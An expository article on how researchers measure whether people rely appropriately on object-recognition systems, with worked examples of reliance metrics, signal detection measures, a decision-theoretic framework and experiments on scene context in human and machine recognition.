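# Testing whether people rely correctly on object-recognition systems

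## What relying correctly on a recognition system means

An object-recognition system is software that names the objects in an image. A classifier gives one label for the whole picture; a detector also marks where each object is. In many settings a person then decides whether to act on the label, so the quality of the final decision depends on both the person and the software. Researchers who study reliance ask whether people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. They take much of their vocabulary from older work on pilots, ship crews and plant operators who supervised automatic equipment.

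Suppose an analyst is checking aerial photographs of a road. One shows a dark, blurred shape near the edge of the tarmac. The system draws a box around the shape and labels it "vehicle", with the number 0.87. The analyst must accept or reject the label, and nobody is available to tell her which is right.

The number is a confidence score. A higher score means the system's calculation favoured the label more strongly. A score of 0.87 can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the label is right only if someone has compared the system's scores with the true answers and found that labels scored 0.87 are right about 87 per cent of the time.

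The analyst can see the whole photograph, so she can use the line of the road, the shadows and a shape's size relative to the lane markings to judge what the shape could be. *Using the Forest* illustrates this with a single black blob that looks like a plate, a phone, a pedestrian or a car depending on what surrounds it. The standard detectors of that time used local image features and left out most of the surroundings. *Context in object detection* (2025) reviews the many ways researchers have since tried to include them. However, a label and a box do not show the analyst how much of the scene the system used. She may therefore have evidence that the system did not use. She may also be looking at the same misleading background that caused a wrong label.

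### Trust, reliance and accuracy

The analyst describes an attitude when she tells an interviewer that she trusts the system, but she takes an action when she accepts the label "vehicle". Neither her attitude nor her action affects whether the shape is a vehicle.

The usual source for the first distinction, between trust and reliance, is *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour that trust can lead to: beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it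 on.

Many authors instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still does. Lee and See preferred a narrower definition because, if trust includes the intention to rely on a system or the act of relying on it, researchers cannot separate its effect from the effects of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do.

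People can rely on advice without trusting the person who gives it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but follows the advice because no better option is available. A customer who trusts the adviser may still reject a particular recommendation.

In an experiment on AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on the system and how often they followed its recommendation. The questionnaire score accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so it was informative but left most of the behaviour unexplained. The correlation also concerns agreement with the advice, whether right or wrong. To find out whether people catch errors, a researcher has to observe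 how they respond when the system is wrong.

Lee and See used calibration to relate trust to the third element, the machine's actual capability. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. They also described the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity describes what the trust attaches to. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the detector on lorries but doubt it on motorcycles. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops when fog comes in and recovers when the fog lifts.

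People find it hard to calibrate their trust in a system that is new to them. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe a common pattern in which people first assume that a machine is nearly perfect, then lose that faith when they see it fail. Good performance afterwards can restore their trust, but not their original blind faith.

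Even if the analyst's trust is perfectly calibrated, so that she trusts the detector to be right nine times in ten and it is, she still does not know which outputs are wrong.

### Accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as when the system labels a boulder on the road "vehicle" and the analyst accepts the label. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, as when the system labels a van half hidden by a tree "vehicle" and the analyst dismisses it as a shadow. Appropriate reliance means that the analyst accepts the label for the van and rejects it for the boulder because she can tell them apart, perhaps from their shadows.

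The words "because she can tell" are needed because an analyst who accepts every label will make no mistakes on a morning when every label happens to be right. Her record for that morning will look the same as a careful colleague's.

Some earlier writers on automation did not require this ability. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 definition by Wang and co-authors, who judged reliance by its effect on performance. Under that definition, if a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the human 50 per cent, it is appropriate always to follow the machine. Schemmer and colleagues reconcile this with the stricter definition by separating random errors from systematic ones. Nobody can spot a random error, so the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average. Systematic errors have a pattern that a person may be able to recognise, and when they can, it is better to judge each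 case separately.

Recognition systems can make errors that a careful person could catch as well as errors that no one could. If a detector repeatedly labels boulders on roads as vehicles, an attentive analyst could learn the pattern. But if a shape is too blurred for anyone to identify, she has no way to check the label, and her judgement is not really at fault if she accepts a wrong one. A test of appropriate reliance therefore needs images in which a careful person has some chance of telling right labels from wrong ones.

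### Answering first, or seeing the output at once

Researchers usually present the system's output in one of two ways. In the sequential arrangement, the analyst first looks at the photograph alone and records her answer, then sees the label and may change her answer. This design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system because a judge decides after an advisor gives an opinion. In the concurrent arrangement, the photograph appears with the box and label already on it, and she answers once.

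The analyst's first answer, recorded before she sees the system's label, helps explain her final one. Suppose she ends up calling a boulder a vehicle. If she first wrote "vehicle", the system confirmed her own mistake, but if she first wrote "boulder" and then switched, the label led her into error. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important as well as scientifically useful. Their two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), use only cases in which the first answer and the system's output differ.

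Most researchers have followed them in recording it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used the sequential arrangement and four used the concurrent one, including some that used both.

The popular sequential test, which asks for a person's own answer before showing the system's, may show less over-reliance than the same people would show at work. Much software puts the box on the image from the start, so an analyst may never form her own opinion before she sees the label. Asking for that opinion makes her look harder. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", the practice of making people think before they accept advice, among the measures that improved reliance in their sample. A concurrent test keeps the natural conditions, but the researcher cannot know what any one person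 would have answered alone and has to compare groups with and without the system.

### From cockpits to AI advice

Parasuraman and Riley named the two kinds of error in 1997, well before anyone applied the names to image labels. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They also used "abuse" for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who remain.

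Disuse, they argued, often starts with false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the event is. In recognition, if one photograph in a thousand contains a vehicle and a detector wrongly marks one empty photograph in a hundred, the analyst will see about ten false boxes for every true one. She will soon learn to dismiss the boxes, including the true ones. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) discussed the same two errors in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. Lee and See opened their review with cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

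Alongside this work, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to let an automatic cue replace one's own checking. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid gave no warning, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. The road analyst would make an omission error if she overlooked a vehicle because the system drew no box around it, and she makes a commission error when she accepts the boulder.

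In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment from the 1990s that shows both. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

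The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students obeyed the aid even though they underrated it and had accurate gauges in plain view, so blind faith alone does not explain the result. They put its reliability at about 82 per cent, when by Skitka's count it was 94 per cent. Because they were students handling several tasks at once, we can infer little about trained analysts from the exact rates. But according to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and training or instructions cannot prevent it. The idea has since entered policy, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024),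 in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's control over an AI system.

Lee and See treated reliance, for simplicity, as a choice to engage or disengage a machine. Work on AI advice now examines responses to individual outputs. A recognition system gives a new output for every image, so researchers can score each acceptance and each rejection separately. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the behavioural definition to language models, whose answers can be partly right and so are harder to score than a label on a road photograph. A weakness of the newer experiments is that 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants or crowd workers.

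### Why test accuracy does not predict the final decisions

Developers measure a system's accuracy by running it on images with known answers. Its accuracy may differ on the analyst's photographs, which may be darker or more blurred than the test images. Even if it is the same, the figure describes the system's labels before anyone has accepted or rejected them.

For a yes-or-no decision such as "vehicle or not", the relation is simple. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, and r the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects. Then:

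final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

A developer's test supplies p and leaves a and r unknown. Invented figures show how much they matter:

| System accuracy (p) | Correct outputs accepted (a) | Wrong outputs rejected (r) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 90.75% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| 85% | 95% | 80% | 92.75% |

The least accurate system leads to the best decisions here because its errors are the easiest to spot. The middle row is plausible. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which describes an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, reports that participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

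The formula also implies that a person improves on the system alone only if she catches more wrong outputs than she rejects correct ones. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, an analyst who rejects 5 per cent of its correct labels must catch 45 per cent of the wrong ones just to match its accuracy. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, an analyst who rejects 1 per cent of its correct labels must catch 99 per cent of the wrong ones. Better systems leave less room for a reviewer to help, which makes complementarity, in which the pair does better than either alone, harder to reach.

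In Skitka's experiment, the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students without it responded correctly to 83.68 events on average, and students with it to 88.67, so the aid helped overall. Subtracting the results for the 88 ordinary events leaves the other twelve, of which the unaided students got about 11.8 right and the aided students about 5.6. If the aided students had kept their gains on the ordinary events and matched the unaided students on the other twelve, they would have averaged nearly 95. That figure is a little high, because Skitka counted any response to the silent events as a success, even a wrong one.

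## How correct reliance is measured

After a sequential test, the researcher knows whether the person's first answer, the system's answer, and the person's final answer were right for each image. This gives eight possible combinations. Most measures of reliance are ratios between counts of these combinations, and they differ mainly in which combinations they leave out.

Suppose the road analyst sorts 200 photographs into "vehicle" and "no vehicle". She and the system are both right on 120 photographs and both wrong on 20. Because there are only two labels, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on all 140 of these photographs and she leaves her answers unchanged. On another 40 she is wrong and the system is right, and she switches to the system's label on 30 of them. On the remaining 20 she is right and the system is wrong, and she keeps her own label on 8.

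Working alone, the analyst is right on 120 + 20 = 140 photographs, or 70 per cent. The system alone is right on 120 + 40 = 160, or 80 per cent. Her final answers are right on 120 + 30 + 8 = 158, or 79 per cent. The system raises her accuracy by nine percentage points, but her final answers are slightly less accurate than the system's because she corrects 8 of its errors and rejects 10 of its correct labels.

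### Three ways of classifying the same answers

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the research literature, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The table gives their classification of the eight combinations, and its last column gives the number of photographs from the invented example.

| First answer | System output | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Photographs |
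|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 30 |
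| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 120 |

Under the traditional view, a researcher compares only the system's output with the person's final answer. This also works for concurrent tests because it doesn't require a first answer. However, it can't distinguish reliance from agreement. The analyst chose the same wrong label as the system for 20 photographs before seeing its output, yet all 20 count as over-reliance. The 120 photographs that both got right count as appropriate reliance, although she could have ignored the system and reached the same answers.

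Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to remove this ambiguity. They score only the four combinations in which either the person or the system was right at first, but not both. This leaves out the errors that person and system share. Of the 42 errors in the analyst's final answers, 20 come from photographs that both the analyst and the system got wrong at first. Shared errors matter a great deal in research on scene context, because a misleading background may lead the person and the system to the same wrong label. The person would then accept the label, and neither RAIR nor RSR would change.

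Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023 to measure how much a technology influences its users' decisions, for better or worse. They classify all eight combinations of right and wrong for the person's first answer, the system's answer and the person's final answer, including those in which the person abandons an answer that the system agrees with. They use "over-reliance" to mean switching from one's own answer to the system's, whether or not the system is right. "Under-reliance" means abandoning an answer that both had given, and "self-reliance" means keeping one's own answer when the system disagrees. An adjective indicates whether the final answer was right, so "beneficial over-reliance" is a switch to a correct label, which most other researchers would call appropriate.

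All three classifications become harder to apply when there are more than two labels, as there usually are in object recognition. The analyst might label a motorcycle "boulder" while the system labels it "car". If she then switches to the system's answer, she replaces one error with another. The traditional view would count her switch as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view would leave it out.

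### The common formulas

The table below gives the usual formulas and the analyst's results. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out all the formulas except those for over-reliance and under-reliance, which here follow the traditional view.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the system ÷ all answers | 182 ÷ 200 = 91% |
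| Switch fraction | Switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 42 ÷ 60 = 70% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | Correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs | 10 ÷ 160 = 6.25% |
| RAIR | Switches to a correct output ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the system right | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| RSR | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the system wrong | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
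| Accuracy on initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 38 ÷ 60 = 63.3% |

The analyst's agreement fraction is 91 per cent, but she had already reached 140 of the 182 matching answers by herself. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this measure cannot separate reliance from ordinary agreement. Some researchers use the switch fraction to avoid this problem, but it counts helpful and harmful switches alike. Her switch fraction of 70 per cent includes 30 helpful switches and 12 harmful ones.

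For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the system's. If the analyst first puts the chance of a vehicle at 40 per cent, the system puts it at 87 and she settles on 70, the weight is 30 ÷ 47, or about 0.64. This measure, too, does not show whether she was right to move.

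RAIR and RSR do depend on who was right, and with them we can rebuild the analyst's final accuracy:

final accuracy = share where both are right + RAIR × share where only the system is right + RSR × share where only the person is right

For the analyst, this is 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.79. Like the example, the formula assumes that people keep their answer when the system agrees with it.

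Researchers also use "over-reliance" for different fractions. One is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, which for the analyst is 32 of 40, or 80 per cent. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only the 12 right answers that she changed to wrong ones and divides them by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. Dividing the same 12 by the 20 cases in which she was right and the system was wrong gives 60 per cent, which is 1 − RSR. Under-reliance varies in the same way, from 6.25 per cent of all correct outputs to 16.7 per cent of disagreements (10 ÷ 60). Readers comparing two studies therefore have to check the denominators first.

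Small denominators are another problem. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions in batches of six, with a system that was right on four questions in each batch and wrong on two. A participant's RSR for a batch was based on at most those two questions, so it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone who first got both wrong. One batch is therefore too little to judge an individual by, but averages over many participants can still be informative. The experiment found, for example, that people who overestimated their own scores tended to under-rely on the system.

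RAIR and RSR also depend on which images a person gets wrong at first. If an expert errs only on the most blurred photographs, her RAIR is based on hard cases, while a novice's is based partly on easy ones. Even if their scores are equal, they were measured on images of different difficulty.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

The analyst's RAIR of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because she would score 1.00 by accepting every output. She could also get a perfect RSR by always ignoring the system. We want to measure how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones separately from her general readiness to accept them. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made under uncertainty, gives a number for each.

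*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice by treating correct outputs as the signal and wrong outputs as the noise. Suppose that the labels the analyst disagrees with vary in how plausible they seem to her. Correct labels seem more plausible on average, but some wrong labels seem more plausible than some correct ones. She accepts a label if its plausibility passes a threshold, which she may have set without knowing it.

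Her ability to tell the groups apart is called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In the basic model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, d′ is the distance between the averages of two bell-shaped distributions, measured in standard deviations. Her readiness to accept depends on the threshold, and its measure is the response bias, c. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (HR), the share of correct outputs that she accepts, and the false-alarm rate (FAR), the share of wrong outputs that she accepts:

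d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

Berger and colleagues include only the cases in which the person and the system first disagreed. With two labels, the hit rate then equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR. The analyst's rates are 0.75 and 0.60, which give a d′ of 0.42 and a c of −0.46. She is only slightly able to tell the system's correct labels from its wrong ones, and she tends to accept them. If we included the 140 photographs on which she and the system first agreed, her d′ would be 0.69 and her c −1.19, so researchers need to report which images they included.

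RAIR and RSR are therefore informative only as a pair. If they add up to 1, d′ is zero. Someone who ignored the photographs and switched at random in three out of four disagreements would be expected to have a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.25. The analyst's RAIR was also 0.75, so her RSR of 0.40 is the only evidence that she did better than random switching.

Real people often lean towards rejecting advice instead. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and judging hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the system, they adopted 34 per cent of its correct advice and rejected 80 per cent of its wrong advice. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. By this rough calculation, the participants were about as good as the invented analyst at telling right advice from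 wrong, but far more reluctant to accept advice. If she had behaved as they did, her final accuracy would have been 74.8 per cent instead of 79.

The two rates are estimates because four of the ten datasets came from experiments that gave advice to one group and none to another. For those four, Berger and colleagues used the difference between the groups to infer how many people had switched. They set a case's rate to zero when the difference ran the wrong way or exceeded the possible change. This method can score concurrent tests, but it yields only group averages, so it cannot identify which people changed their minds.

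When the system is more accurate than the person, leaning towards acceptance generally helps, but changing the threshold can improve accuracy only to a limited extent. The system is right on 40 of the analyst's 60 disputed photographs. If her d′ stayed at 0.42, her best threshold would lead her to accept about 97 per cent of the correct labels and 92 per cent of the wrong ones, for a final accuracy of about 80.1 per cent, barely above that of the system alone. To improve much further, she would have to get better at recognising the system's errors.

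Final accuracy alone can hide such differences. A colleague who switched on 26 of the 40 photographs and kept her answer on 12 of the 20 would also finish with 158 right answers, but her d′ would be 0.64 and she would have almost no bias toward switching or keeping her answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement can both hide such differences, and reports that the way a system presents its advice can shift even experts' thresholds.

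Researchers can also treat the vehicle itself as the signal and measure how well the analyst detects vehicles, with or without help. The system then has a d′ of its own. The analyst should need less evidence to answer "vehicle" when the system has drawn a box, because the box makes a vehicle more likely. A shift in her threshold therefore shows automation bias only if it is larger than the system's record justifies.

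In a short test, a participant may accept none of the wrong outputs, which makes the false-alarm rate zero and z(0) infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of accepted outputs and 1 to the total, so that none out of two becomes 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. With so few cases, the correction largely determines the result. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to score how well people told AI teammates from human ones. Another option is to use A′ and B″D, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses as nonparametric counterparts of d′ and c. These measures do not assume bell-shaped distributions.

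### Judging a decision by what the person could know

All these measures compare the analyst's answers with the truth, which she did not know when she answered. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this is the wrong standard for reliance. If the system is nearly always right on a certain kind of photograph and the analyst has no reason to doubt it, she is right to accept its label even when the label turns out to be wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had already distinguished "outcome-graded" reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, from "strategy-graded" reliance, judged by which of the two, the person or the system, could be expected to do better.

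Guo and colleagues also show that the outcome standard can lead to contradictory advice, as it does in the invented example. The analyst and the system together did worse than the system alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. But she accepted 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejected only 6.25 per cent of the correct ones, which suggests that she should follow it less.

Their alternative first defines reliance neutrally, as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. With two labels, this is the switch fraction, which is 70 per cent for the analyst. The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which a perfectly rational person would follow the system, given the same information and the same rewards for right answers. This person knows how often the analyst and the system are right in each kind of case, but has to choose between their answers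 without knowing the correct one.

Suppose 40 of the 60 disputed photographs show clear weather and 20 show fog. The system is right on 36 of the clear ones but only 4 of the foggy ones, where the analyst is right on the other 16. If the weather is the only clue to who is right, a rational person would follow the system in clear weather and the analyst in fog, and would get 36 + 16 = 52 of the disputed photographs right. With the 120 that both got right, this makes 172, or 86 per cent.

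This ideal decision-maker chooses as well as anyone could with the same clue and the same two answers, but outcome measures still make her look flawed. Her RAIR is 0.90 and her RSR is 0.80. She accepts 24 of the 40 wrong outputs, so her over-reliance is 60 per cent. Four of those 24 were in clear weather, and on the other 20 the analyst had made the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues use four scores to locate the losses of a real person:

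- The baseline is the score of whichever is better alone, the person or the system. Here it is the system's 80 per cent.
- The benchmark is the rational person's score, 86 per cent.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for a rational person who has to follow the system as often as the real person did. At 42 disagreements out of 60, she would follow it on all 40 clear photographs and 2 foggy ones, and would average 85.4 per cent.
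- The actual score is the analyst's 79 per cent.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the analyst's actual score, and it comes from following the system on the wrong images. Her reliance loss is 0.6 points and her discrimination loss is 6.4. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance from baseline to benchmark, here 6 points, which gives 0.10 and 1.07. A warning to trust the system less would therefore raise her score very little, but learning how fog affects the system could raise it a lot.

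The advice is contradictory because the appropriate level of reliance depends on whether the analyst can see the weather. If she could not, a rational person in her place would always follow the system, and her 70 per cent would be under-reliance. Since she can see it, the appropriate level is 40 ÷ 60, or 67 per cent, so 70 per cent is slight over-reliance.

The framework uses payoffs, so a researcher can penalize a missed vehicle more than a false alarm. It also gives little weight to harmless differences in reliance. For example, when the person and the system are about equally likely to be right and nothing indicates which of them is right in a given case, any level of reliance gives much the same result.

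Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, including Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's test of whether people could spot fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better at this than the participants (87 per cent against 51, according to Berger and colleagues) that even a rational person would have gained little from the participants' opinions. So the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity, however well people relied on the system.

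In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test. People using the system did better than people or the system alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that they followed it too often, but this explained little of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall came from following the system on the wrong questions.

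In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. In the reanalysis, participants who answered before seeing the system's prediction (a sequential test) had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start (a concurrent test), but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer seems to have brought their rate of reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognize when to rely on the system.

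The objection to outcome measures matters less when a researcher compares two groups on the same photographs, because luck largely evens out over many images. If one group has a higher RAIR and the same RSR, it made better use of the system, whatever the limits of the task. Guo and colleagues themselves calculate the actual score from outcomes. But a researcher cannot tell from an average how high a score was possible. In the fog example, the best available result is an RSR of 0.80 combined with a RAIR of 0.90, and a researcher who took 1.00 as the target would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the user.

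Another answer is to test people only on images whose errors they can detect. This narrows the gap between the two standards but closes it only if the errors are unmistakable, because a clue like fog makes an error likely, not certain. A test with only unmistakable errors may be too easy for us to learn much about ordinary work.

The most serious difficulty is practical, because calculating the benchmark requires knowing what a rational person could have inferred from each image, and every photograph is different. Guo and colleagues bound the benchmark with an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper estimate, they treat the collected data as everything there is to know. When every case is unique, their rational person effectively knows the right answers, which reintroduces the hindsight they object to. In the invented example, this estimate would be 90 per cent, the share of photographs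 on which at least one of the two was right. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group. They used the upper estimate in their main analysis and report that the lower one supported the same conclusions. With photographs, the lower estimate depends on how the researcher groups them, and a grouping that ignores shadows will miss what an analyst can learn from shadows.

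The objection therefore shows that outcomes shouldn't be used to blame the user, but they still matter for safety. If the analyst misses 32 of 40 wrong labels, the people responsible for the road need to know, even if no reasonable person would have caught more than 16.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it assumes the person both forms an opinion and considers the system's, and that the final answer is one of the two. This assumption suits choosing a label better than placing a box, where an analyst may settle on a position in between. The creators also acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

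### Twenty-two studies without a common measure

Published experiments have not settled on any of these approaches. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and found 729 results. They kept peer-reviewed experiments on human decisions that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and dropped those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the 22 that remained, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

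Sixteen of the 22 reported final accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and under-reliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction appeared in eight each. Five of the 13 that reported over-reliance did not report under-reliance. A fall in over-reliance is hard to interpret on its own, because people who grow more suspicious of all outputs will also accept fewer wrong ones.

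The review reports mixed results for attempts to improve reliance, which may be partly due to differences in how studies measure it. An intervention that makes people more cautious will lower over-reliance and raise RSR, but it may also lower RAIR and leave accuracy unchanged. Whether it counts as a success depends on which measure the researcher reports.

Other differences add to the difficulty. Nearly all the studies used novices, and seven of the 22 used a simulated system. Only a few of the tasks involved recognising things in images, such as birds, leaves and handwritten digits. Others included loan approvals, trip planning and logic puzzles. Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures and for tests with people who know the task.

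They also note that most studies do not track how reliance changes over time. A single figure for a whole session can hide a change partway through, as when the advice gets worse in the Paderborn experiment described later. Pooling results across images can also hide poor reliance on misleading scenes behind good reliance on normal ones, unless the researcher scores each context condition separately.

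## What scene context does to human and machine recognition

To score misleading scenes separately, a researcher first has to know how they affect the person and the system when each works alone. Vision scientists have tested both on the same altered images. No participant sees a system's label, so these experiments do not measure reliance, but they give some idea of which errors a person could catch.

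### Ways of changing the scene

The simplest way to remove context is to crop the photograph to the object, or to cover everything else with grey. Blurring the surroundings removes less, because a blurred road is still a grey band with green on either side. Researchers can increase the blur in steps to find out how much detail in the surroundings people need to recognize the object.

Researchers often make the context misleading by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, such as a car into a kitchen. The pasted car may have sharp edges, the wrong lighting or an odd size, any of which could make it harder to recognise. Researchers therefore also paste the car onto a different road. If people recognise the car less well in the kitchen than on the second road, pasting alone cannot explain the difference.

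In a 3D simulator, researchers can move an object before the program draws the picture, so there are no pasted edges. They can also break one rule at a time, for example by lifting a mug off the table (gravity), putting a microwave in a bathroom (which objects usually occur together) or enlarging an apple to the size of a chair (relative size). However, the pictures look less natural than photographs.

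Some newer experiments use inpainting, in which an image generator replaces one object with another. This can leave faint traces that make the new object stand out. Other researchers leave the photograph unedited and change the question. For example, they show a baseball field and ask about a vehicle in the background instead of a bat. However, the vehicle may also be smaller or harder to see than the bat.

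### What people and models recognise at a glance

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2020) reports ten experiments using 2,259 photographs of everyday objects in 55 categories. Each experiment had 80 online participants. They first saw a box marking where the object would appear, then the photograph, which was shown for only 200 milliseconds in most of the experiments. They then typed one word to name the object. An answer was correct if it matched any name given by other people who had seen the whole photograph without a time limit.

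The participants needed the scene most when the object was small. For objects about one degree of visual angle across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, accuracy was 4.7 times higher with the whole photograph than with the object alone. For objects eight times as wide, it was only 1.1 times higher.

Participants needed only rough information about the scene to benefit from it. Moderate blurring of the surroundings made no measurable difference, although heavy blurring removed the whole benefit. Participants also did just as well when the researchers cut the photograph into four pieces and shuffled the ones without the object, but not when they cut it into 16 or 64. Surroundings with the same texture but no recognisable content did not help. In one experiment, the surroundings were shown alone and removed before the object appeared, and recognition improved even when they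 were shown for only 25 milliseconds. A misleading scene may therefore influence the road analyst before she has looked properly at the shape.

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepLab and YOLO3, both from 2018, and their own network, CATNet, on the same images. CATNet processes an enlarged crop of the object alongside the whole image. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later added other networks to the comparison, including the team's own CRTNet. CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, and gives more weight to the first when its estimated confidence in that prediction is high. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for objects about two degrees across.

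| | Original scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Object alone | Pasted into a wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 38.9 | 22.3 |
| CRTNet (2021) | 78.4 | 81.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| CATNet (2020) | 53.0 | 46.5 | 22.1 | 10.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | 44.3 | 27.3 | 16.5 | 20.1 |
| DenseNet, given only the crop (2017) | 45.4 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 39.7 |

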